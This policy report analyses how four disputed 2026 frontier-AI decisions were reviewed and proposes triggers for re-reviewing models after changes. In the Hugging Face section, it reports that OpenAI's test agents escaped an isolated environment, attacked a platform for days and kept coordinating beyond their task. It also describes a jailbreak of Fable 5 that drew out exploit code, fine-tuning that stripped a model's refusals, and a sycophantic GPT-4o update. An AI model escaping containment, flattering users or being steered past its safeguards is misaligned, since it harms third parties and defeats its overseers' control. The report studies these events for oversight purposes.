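Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure against AI disasters. A government can cover far larger losses than a private insurer. Every developer that trained a model above a compute threshold would have to join the programme and pay a fee for each training run. The programme would also support research on safety and risk estimation. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, a measure of the computation used in training. If the fee depended on nothing else, careful and careless developers would pay the same for models trained with the same effective compute. To charge them differently, officials would need to inspect their safeguards.

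## Four contested safety decisions of 2026

In 2026, companies and governments made four decisions about frontier models that others then publicly disputed. Together they are the closest thing yet to a real-world test of the arrangements that lawmakers and researchers have proposed.

| Decision | Who judged first | Who reviewed | How long it took | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withholding Mythos (April) | Anthropic | Nobody with clear power to overrule the company | Eight weeks to an executive order | A voluntary federal review |
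| Taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline (June) | Anthropic, then the Commerce Department | Congress, afterwards; a lawsuit ended without a ruling | 18 days until the department lifted the order | A new filter, and closer cooperation with the government |
| Running the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in (July) | OpenAI | METR, by arrangement with OpenAI; state attorneys general | 36 days from OpenAI's announcement to METR's report, 118 to California's lawsuit | Tighter test environments; the lawsuit is pending |
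| Stopping early British access to models (September) | The White House | Nobody | About two weeks | The White House restored access |

### Anthropic withholds Mythos

On 7 April, Anthropic decided against a general release of its model Claude Mythos Preview. It gave access to about fifty organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) cites the company's main evidence, that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model it was not selling.

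Anthropic did not need any outside body to agree to this decision. The evidence came from its own tests, but the partners could check whether the flaws in their software were real. Anthropic's caution was easy to believe because the decision cost it sales, and companies rarely have to defend such decisions.

The White House objected when Anthropic wanted to add another 70 organisations. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House cited national security and questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its users and the government. The second concern was about the government's own access, not public safety. It also suggests another possible motive for a limited release, since a company short of computing power cannot serve everyone. On 2 June Anthropic widened access to roughly 200 organisations, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive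 Order on AI and Cybersecurity*. That was more than the plan the White House had opposed would have included.

President Trump signed an executive order on the same day. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared that a similar policy would blunt America's technological edge, as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) recounts. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The final text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks for much less:

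- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
- Developers and officials may choose those partners together.
- Officials may not treat this part of the order as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance.

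The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public release. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify. The order also does not specify what happens if a test goes badly, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

Agencies had sixty days to write the framework under which the government would review the next model. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the administration had declined to publish it and that groups on the left and right were asking for its release. By contrast, Anthropic had published 244 pages on the model it was withholding.

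### The Commerce Department takes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), its staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, and none of them found a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved Fable days before its release, according to people close to the matter.

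Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter that led it to switch off both models. Anthropic had made the first judgement, but from then on the arrangement was regulator-first, because foreign access stayed barred until the department agreed. Officials gave their reasons in pieces, over several weeks:

- In the letter, Lutnick cited laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. This comes from a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).
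- Officials told Anthropic verbally about a possible jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw.
- An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) spoke of hardening the government's own national security apparatus, which might take a few weeks.
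- In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

Anthropic checked the Amazon finding and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But it also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's experts did not share the concern that prompted the order.

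The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet he restricted all foreign nationals. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often sends private "is-informed" letters like this one to stop exports to particular customers, but had never sent one so broad.

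It is also unclear whether a person who types a question into a chatbot and reads the answer has received an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export unless the underlying technology was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the government's best reply, which is that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own on the answers, so access might amount to handing over the technology.

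Anthropic and its customers had few ways to obtain a review:

1. Anthropic could apply for a licence. As Kessler explained to Congress, the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but nobody outside the Commerce Department has to approve an is-informed letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that no interagency review took place. The department could therefore impose the ban with less scrutiny than it would give a request to be excused from it.
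2. A customer could go to court, though Congress has exempted export control orders from the usual review of agency decisions. Legion LegalTech, a company with staff in Canada who used Fable 5, sued on 23 June and argued that the department had exceeded its legal authority. It dropped the case after the department lifted the restrictions, according to its law firm's notice, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on the question.
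3. Members of Congress could ask questions, as some did by letter on 18 June and at the July hearing, but they could not lift the order by doing so.

Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed it to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that appropriate safeguards were in place. Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, stayed offline for four more days. This sequence makes sense if the government wanted trusted defenders to get Mythos, the hacking tool, first, but it is hard to explain if the danger was a jailbreak of Fable.

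Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI did this at the government's request, without an order. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the executive order's voluntary route. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model will remember that Anthropic lost two products for nearly three weeks.

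Anthropic regained permission by training a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. These promises probably matter more for public safety than the classifier, because they apply to future models.

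The argument for such a power is that some dangers require immediate action. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, three days would have been a good response time, and a slower public process could have left the model open to attackers for weeks. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear procedures. Letting the government act first and justify its order within days would address both concerns, and the FRONTIER Act proposes something similar.

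The order also took Fable 5 away from British hospitals, banks and government researchers. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the British government asked for an exemption and did not get one.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It judged the tests safe because the models were working in an environment cut off from the internet. No outsider had to approve that judgement, which turned out to be wrong. OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped that environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, for about two and a half days.

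Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out by itself. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that this was days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only after someone had alerted the FBI. So OpenAI learned of the failure after the victim did, even though it has the best view of its own models.

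OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and published its full account on 26 August. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the attack to a research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its main findings, and let METR send its own investigators.

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They published on the same day as the company and state that, apart from the exceptions they note, OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions. Five weeks from disclosure to an outside report is fast, while the experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities who reviewed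 the 737 MAX's certification worked for months.

METR's team investigated how the agents had behaved, not whether OpenAI's managers had been careless. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers to their test (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). The damage therefore depended partly on how long OpenAI took to notice, which bears on its responsibility. OpenAI also controlled whether there was an investigation, though its willingness to allow one set a useful precedent. In September Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI, Semafor reported.

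The European Commission could not yet enforce its rules in July, and it sent its first formal requests for information nearly five weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Having enforcement powers earlier might not have helped much, because the rules largely exclude prototypes that a company uses only internally.

American states acted first, using general powers. A coalition of attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI in August, and the Iowa Attorney General accused the company of testing its model without reasonable controls. Alabama opened an investigation later that month. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced his own in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November.

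Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's allegations that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the whole community shares. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court accepts those figures, official questioning revealed about three times as many incidents as voluntary disclosure.

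According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the lawsuit appears to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That defence is fair only if OpenAI's controls were no worse than its rivals', which nobody outside the companies can yet judge.

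The money at stake may be small. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, but a different count could produce a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and a court order requiring it to change its practices. Such an order could leave a judge supervising how OpenAI tests its models without a regulator's technical staff or an agency decision to defer to.

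OpenAI has moved its tests into more isolated environments, restricted their internet access and added monitoring. It made those changes itself, months before any court could have ordered them.

### Washington stops Britain's early tests

AISI routinely tested Anthropic's models before release until Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes Mythos 5.1 as the first Anthropic model the institute had missed. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week earlier.

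The White House then asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others to stop giving the institute new models early. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, dates the request to late September. It also presents Anthropic's refusal over Mythos 5.1 as a result of the request, but the reported dates put the refusal first. Either the government asked earlier than reported or Anthropic refused for its own reasons. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

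The administration argued on principle that American officials should test American developers' models first, but it offered no evidence about any model. Trump added that "globalist" organisations should not interfere. The companies did not object, according to a Politico report cited by Kommersant. A government can reasonably want to test first, but two teams can test a model at the same time, and Britain's may be stronger. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

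No court or agency reviewed the request. British ministers lobbied against it, and on 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced that the institute would regain access. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping ministers and technology executives talk. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Access resumed, and AISI went on to test an early version of Mythos 5.2.

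In the same week, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to the Reuters report *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The administration was thus requiring more of developers at home while loosening its control over testing abroad.

### Speed, legal power and effects abroad

The Commerce Department took the fastest official action because it had the fewest steps to follow. It stopped two models three days after their release, and did not have to publish evidence or get another department's agreement. California, which has to prove its case, took almost four months to file a lawsuit, and a judgment could take years. METR took five weeks, but it could not order OpenAI to do anything.

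Apart from the Commission's requests for information, officials relied on export controls, consumer law, public nuisance law and a private request, none of which was designed for judging frontier models. The voluntary White House Accord of September did not fill that gap. The choice of law also shaped the remedy. Export law let Lutnick restrict foreigners, although his stated worry was a jailbreak that Americans could use just as easily.

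Foreign governments had no formal way to object in either of the two cases that affected them. Britain lobbied in both, unsuccessfully in June and successfully in October. Several technology executives have since called for a coordinated global approach, which Trump has rejected.

### How often each arrangement fails

These four decisions don't show which arrangement fails most often. People know about them because somebody disputed them, so the sample leaves out models that caused no trouble and failures that nobody noticed. Nobody has published how many comparable decisions developers made in 2026. If two went badly, the failure rate would be 4 per cent out of 50 decisions but 0.4 per cent out of 500.

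The evidence on the regulator-first side comes from a single episode, which officials improvised. Fable 5 might have fared better under a licensing agency with published tests and a right of appeal. Such an agency might also have let it go on sale just the same, since agencies in the department had reportedly approved it days before the ban. No one can observe the alternatives either, such as what attackers would have done with Mythos if Anthropic had sold it to everyone in April.

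Even the most precise figure in the four cases, the 80 incidents that Bonta attributes to OpenAI, is hard to interpret without knowing how many such tests OpenAI ran. Eighty incidents would be a much higher rate in a thousand tests than in a million. No other developer has been made to produce a count for comparison.

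## Review when the system changes between review cycles

A reviewer judges a model as it was when tested. The company then keeps changing the model, the software around it and who can use it, so the judgement may be wrong within months. Rules deal with this through *triggers*, conditions that require someone to reassess the model. Whether a trigger works depends mostly on who decides that a change is large enough to count.

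### What can change

| What changes | Example | Who is likely to know first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The company swaps in a compressed copy that is cheaper to run | The company |
| Later training | More reinforcement learning makes the model better at long tasks | The company |
| Tools and running time | The model gets laboratory software, or longer to reason about each question | The company, or a customer who connects the tool |
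| Safeguards | The company loosens a filter that refused too many harmless questions | The company |
| Users | Access widens from vetted partners to the public | The company |
| Internal use | Staff let the model run experiments by itself | A few employees |
| Outside knowledge | Somebody finds a prompt that gets round the refusals | An outsider |

In the last row, the model stays the same and only the evidence about it changes, as when Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws in June 2026. A rule that requires review only when the developer modifies its model would miss such cases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for this problem by treating a one-off capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

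Changes also interact. For example, a looser filter matters more once the model can operate laboratory software. A reviewer who clears six changes separately has tested none of the 15 pairs they form.

### How fast models change

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year up to May 2025. The 25 April update made the model flatter its users so much that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the flattery.

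The pace in 2026 was similar. Between early April and the start of September, Anthropic announced four models, widened access to one of them and added a new classifier to another. A yearly review held on 1 April would not have covered any of these changes until the following spring.

The developers' rules change too. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 24 February 2026, and by 8 July the framework had reached version 3.4. Anthropic described the April revision, which clarified the definition of the threshold for automated AI research, as minor. Even so, an auditor checking whether the company kept to its framework must first establish which version applied on which day.

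Brundage and colleagues expect some audit findings to become misleading within days or weeks, though they base this on judgement rather than measurement. No developer publishes a count of its material changes, so any yearly figure for them is an assumption.

### Reviews by the calendar

The simplest trigger for a review is a date. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to review its safety framework at least once a year. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and reports to the office in writing. GovAI notes that Anthropic has voluntarily committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months.

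Fixed review dates don't depend on anyone noticing that a system has changed, but a change made between dates can go unreviewed until the next one. The scope of the review also matters. California's yearly review covers the company's framework, so a company could complete it on time without re-examining any particular model.

Frequent scheduled reviews take staff time. While experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice, one industry submission argued that six-monthly reports on frameworks were not based on risk and would divert safety engineers into redundant paperwork. This argument is somewhat persuasive for matters that change slowly, such as who signs off a release, and the final Code calls for a framework assessment every twelve months. It is much weaker for a company's strongest model, which may change several times in six months.

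### Reviews after an event

SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a new transparency report before or when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

The statute does not define "substantially modified" but requires a company to describe in its framework how it decides whether a model has been. The Carnegie study by Ziosi and co-authors lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law, and this definition is a good place to start. OpenAI gives examples of changes that could lead it to update a report under the EU's rules, such as further training that materially changes what a model can do, but its framework has no measure of how large a change makes a model "substantially modified"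 under California's law. Anthropic used the same phrase for updates to published model documentation when it set out what it wanted from a transparency law.

Google DeepMind's framework provides for a new risk assessment when a later version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 10 per cent for evaluation frequency, partly because a company that waits until it notices a jump in ability may find that its safeguards are no longer adequate. The trigger is also somewhat circular, since the company has to test the model to learn whether a new assessment is due.

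Accidents are also events, and they are easier to recognise. A signatory of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning that the model was involved, and a death within ten days. Either may also be a reason to reassess the model.

### Measured thresholds

A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument. Under SB 53, a model's compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the law's threshold of 10²⁶, and the model becomes a frontier model.

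Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, anyone who modifies another company's model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a firm that fine-tunes it with 10²³ operations has used a third of 1 per cent of that compute, far below the threshold. The Commission acknowledged that few modifiers would cross it at the time.

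The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, broke down the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The EU's compute test protects small firms reasonably well from duties meant for large ones, but regulators cannot rely on it to decide when to review a model again. A threshold based on test scores would work better for that purpose, as long as testers run the model with its current tools and with its refusals removed.

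### Change plans approved in advance

In some industries a regulator approves a set of future changes together with the original product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can do this for medical devices under a law of December 2022. A company that sells software for spotting strokes on brain scans might want to retrain it on images from new scanners. It would submit a plan with three parts:

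1. A description of the changes it intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the results the new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the effects, including how one change affects another and what all of them do together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Anything outside the plan may need one.

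For decades, federal rule 10 CFR 50.59 has given American nuclear operators a broader permission. An operator may alter a plant without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, unless the change affects the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. The criteria include more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed in the plant's safety report, the possibility of a new type of accident, and a departure from the report's methods of calculation. The operator must record its evaluation, keep it for inspectors, and send the commission a summary of its changes at least every two years.

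A 2014 EU regulation set three levels of review for changes to banks' internal risk models. The biggest changes needed the supervisor's permission, a middle group needed advance notice, and the rest needed notice afterwards. A change to a credit model needed permission if, for example, it cut the risk-weighted assets of the loans it covered by 15 per cent or more, or those of the whole banking group by 1.5 per cent or more. These thresholds applied only to changes that reduced the capital a bank had to hold, so making a model more cautious did not trigger them. The regulation also barred banks from splitting a material change into several smaller ones.

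All three schemes need a baseline for judging a change. The FDA can compare accuracy on a set of scans, a nuclear engineer can check a change against the accidents listed in a safety report, and a bank can run its loans through the old model and the new one. A frontier developer has test scores, but these may understate what its model can do, so an AI change plan should be narrow. It could cover retraining and filter changes whose effects the developer can test within a day or two, and leave out new tools, new groups of users and wider permissions for staff.

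### Monitoring with conditions for withdrawal

The remaining approach is to monitor the model continuously and decide beforehand what would end the permission to use it. Brundage and colleagues call this live certification. An audit would name the conditions the certificate depends on, such as the model version, the safeguard settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would drop to a lower status until someone had reviewed the change. Companies would warn auditors of upcoming changes, and auditors would try not to overreact to trivial ones.

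They suggest matching the frequency of review to the speed of change. Auditors would look at safety culture and security once or twice a year, respond to training runs and releases as they happen, and use automated monitoring of the live model's behaviour. Information security certification already works similarly. But the researchers admit that AI has no agreed definition of a material change, whereas financial auditing has thresholds for material errors.

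The Code of Practice comes closest to making this a rule. Each Model Report has to list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's safety argument would no longer hold. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such measurable condition. A signatory also has to monitor its model after release. If the risk becomes unacceptable, or foreseeably will soon, the signatory must take whatever steps are needed, up to withdrawing or recalling the model.

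Independent evaluators also take part in the monitoring. Unless the Code's exemption for similarly safe models applies, the signatory gives an adequate number of them free access to its most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This is the only trigger here with a real chance of catching a change in outside knowledge, because it does not depend on what the developer has altered.

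### The EU Code's rules for updating a report

The Code combines most of these triggers in its rules on Model Reports.

- **When an update is necessary.** A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification.
- **What counts as grounds.** The Code's examples are that a condition listed in the report has come true; that the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, for instance through further training or more computing power per answer; that people use it in materially different ways; that it or a similar model has been in a serious incident or near miss; or that new developments cast doubt on the earlier tests.
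- **Deliberate changes.** If the company's own change is the reason for the update, and the company will put that change on the market, it has to finish a full risk assessment and the updated report first.
- **Everything else.** The update should follow within "a reasonable amount of time" after the company learns of the problem.
- **The six-month rule.** For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must send an updated report at least every six months. It is exempt if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk.
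- **Delivery.** The AI Office gets the update within five business days of the company's final approval. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may take up to 15 business days, but it has to send a shorter interim report at once.

Each update needs a changelog, but the company does not have to repeat earlier assessments that are still valid. It must also run lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework.

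The rule on deliberate changes is stricter than anything in SB 53. The company must finish its own assessment before it launches the change, but it does not need the AI Office's prior approval. The company also decides whether a change is material.

Under the Code, the first exemption from the six-month rule applies if the model's abilities "have not changed". OpenAI's framework applies it if they "have not materially changed", and commits the company to determine every six months whether an update is needed. If a model received five small improvements, each immaterial by the company's own measure, the Code's wording would oblige OpenAI to update, but under OpenAI's wording that would depend on whether the company considered the improvements together.

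The Model Report must also describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. This is most of what a regulator would need for a change plan. The AI Office receives this information, but the Code does not require the office to approve it or set limits.

### How many unreviewed changes are in use?

A simple formula shows the value of different triggers. Let *m* be the number of material changes per year, *s* the share of those changes that trigger a review, *L* the length of a triggered review in years, and *T* the length of the review cycle in years.

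- The triggers miss *m*(1 − *s*) changes a year. If these are spread evenly, each one waits on average half a cycle, *T*/2, for the next scheduled review. At any moment, *m*(1 − *s*)*T*/2 of them are in use without review.
- The triggers catch *ms* changes a year. If the company launches each one while the review is still going on, it is in use without review for a time *L*. At any moment there are *msL* of these.

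The average number of unreviewed changes in use is therefore *m*(1 − *s*)*T*/2 + *msL*.

If a system changes six times a year, triggers catch half of the changes, reviews take a month and scheduled reviews happen yearly, an average of 1.75 unreviewed changes are in use at any time. The missed changes account for 6 × 0.5 × 1/2 = 1.5 of these, since they wait an average of half a year for the next scheduled review. The caught changes account for the other 6 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 0.25. If the changes came at random times, at least one unreviewed change would be in use for about three-quarters of the year.

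Prior approval removes the second term, because no flagged change goes live before its review ends, but it does nothing about changes that nobody flagged.

| Arrangement, with six changes a year and one-month reviews | Missed changes | Caught changes under review | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cycle, half caught | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| The same, with prior approval | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
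| Six-month cycle, half caught | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Yearly cycle, nine-tenths caught | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Six-month cycle, nine-tenths caught | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| The same, with prior approval | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

When the triggers for review miss many material changes, requiring prior approval cuts total exposure by only a seventh, and a regulator would do better to shorten the review cycle or define a material change more precisely. When the triggers catch nearly all of them, most of the remaining exposure occurs during the reviews, and prior approval cuts the total by three-quarters.

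The formula treats scheduled reviews as instantaneous. If they also took a month, the first row would rise to 2.0. The formula also counts trivial and disastrous changes equally and assumes that reviews find what is wrong. The value of *s* is the hardest to estimate because a regulator cannot count unreported changes.

### One model over a year

The invented company Tern can show how the rules differ in practice. Suppose it is large enough for SB 53, has signed the EU Code, and releases its strongest model on 1 January. The model scores 40 out of 100 on Tern's biology test, which Tern always runs with all the model's current tools attached. Three sets of rules apply:

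- Tern's framework under SB 53 treats a version as "substantially modified" if it scores at least five points more than the version before it.
- Tern's Model Report under the EU Code lists one condition that would undermine its safety argument, namely that the filter blocks fewer than 95 per cent of dangerous test requests.
- An approved change plan, which no frontier AI law yet provides for, lets Tern retrain the model and adjust the filter freely while the score stays at 44 or below and the filter blocks at least 95 per cent. New tools and wider permissions for staff need the regulator's approval, which takes a month. If outsiders defeat the filter, Tern must disconnect the model's laboratory software within two days.

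| Change | SB 53 | EU Code | Approved plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 February: Tern connects laboratory software; score 42 | No report | New assessment and report before launch | Needs approval; launch on 1 March |
| 1 April: further training; score 44 | No report | Tern considers two points immaterial | Launch at once |
| 1 June: looser filter blocks 93 per cent | No report, because the framework looks only at scores | A listed condition has come true; new assessment before launch | Outside the limits; Tern settles for 95 per cent |
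| 1 July: staff let the model run experiments alone | In the summary at the end of September | Update in a "reasonable" time, here a month | Needs approval; staff start on 1 August |
| 1 September: outsiders publish a prompt that defeats the filter | No report | Update in a "reasonable" time, here a month | Software disconnected by 3 September |
| 1 November: further training; score 46 | No report | Tern again considers two points immaterial | Above 44; launch on 1 December |

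A change counts as reviewed once the authority has received a new assessment that covers it or approved it in advance. Under SB 53, the six changes are in use without review for 11, 9, 7, 3, 4 and 2 months of the year. The total is 36 months, or an average of three unreviewed changes in use at any time. The formula gives the same figure for a yearly cycle with no triggers, but it assumes that the scheduled review then covers all the unreviewed changes. The yearly review under SB 53 covers Tern's framework, so most of these changes could stay unreviewed into the following year.

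By November the model scores six points higher than it did in January, but Tern has not had to publish a new report because each update raised the score by less than five points. Tern's definition is at fault because it counts only the rise since the previous version. If it had counted the rise since the last report, the November version would have required a new one. California's law permits either definition, so a company that wants fewer reports can choose the weaker one.

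The EU Code does much better. Its average is 0.5, because the only waits are two months for the April training, one month each for the internal use and the published prompt, and two months for the November training. The June assessment covers the April changes too, because an updated report must be based on a full assessment. But every update restarts the six-month period before the next deadline. Tern's last update was on 1 October, so the next deadline is in April, and the November training could go unreviewed for five months.

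Tern carries out all these assessments itself, with outside evaluators where the Code requires them, and the AI Office may not read the results closely. If Tern had called the laboratory software immaterial too, the office might not have learned of it until June.

Under the change plan, the average is close to zero, but three of Tern's launches each come a month late. Nobody outside the company reviews the April training before it goes live, so the result depends on whether the biology test measures the right thing. If the test misses a dangerous ability, the plan allows Tern to increase that ability.

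### Safety fixes and small changes that add up

The main objection to prior approval is that it delays repairs. Tern would want to retrain its filter within days of the September prompt. Suppose the flaw lets through 100 dangerous answers a day and approval takes 30 days. Waiting would then let through 3,000 dangerous answers. If Tern instead launched the fix at once, and one fix in twenty opened a new hole three times as bad that took 30 days to find, the new hole would let through an expected 0.05 × 300 × 30 = 450. Even if the regulator caught every bad fix, waiting would be better only if more than about a third of fixes went wrong.

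Strict regulators already allow some safety measures without prior approval. Another American nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets an operator depart from its licence in an emergency if the public needs immediate protection and nothing the licence allows would obviously provide it. For the most closely regulated medical devices, a manufacturer may strengthen a warning or add a quality check before the FDA has approved the change. Under the EU Code, Tern can likewise launch its new filter without delay and describe it in the update, because the published prompt undermined Tern's safety argument and the filter helps to restore it.

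A similar exception would suit any system of prior approval for AI. A developer could tighten a filter, disconnect a tool, suspend a group of users or return to an earlier version that a reviewer had cleared, and tell the regulator the same day. A company in OpenAI's position in April 2025 could then have withdrawn the update that made its model flatter users without asking permission.

The exception needs limits, because companies would have a reason to describe upgrades as repairs. Retraining is the difficult case, since training a model to refuse one kind of request may change how it responds to other requests. Tern could launch a retrained model as an emergency fix, but it should then have to retest the whole model within a few weeks and go back to the old version if the biology score had risen.

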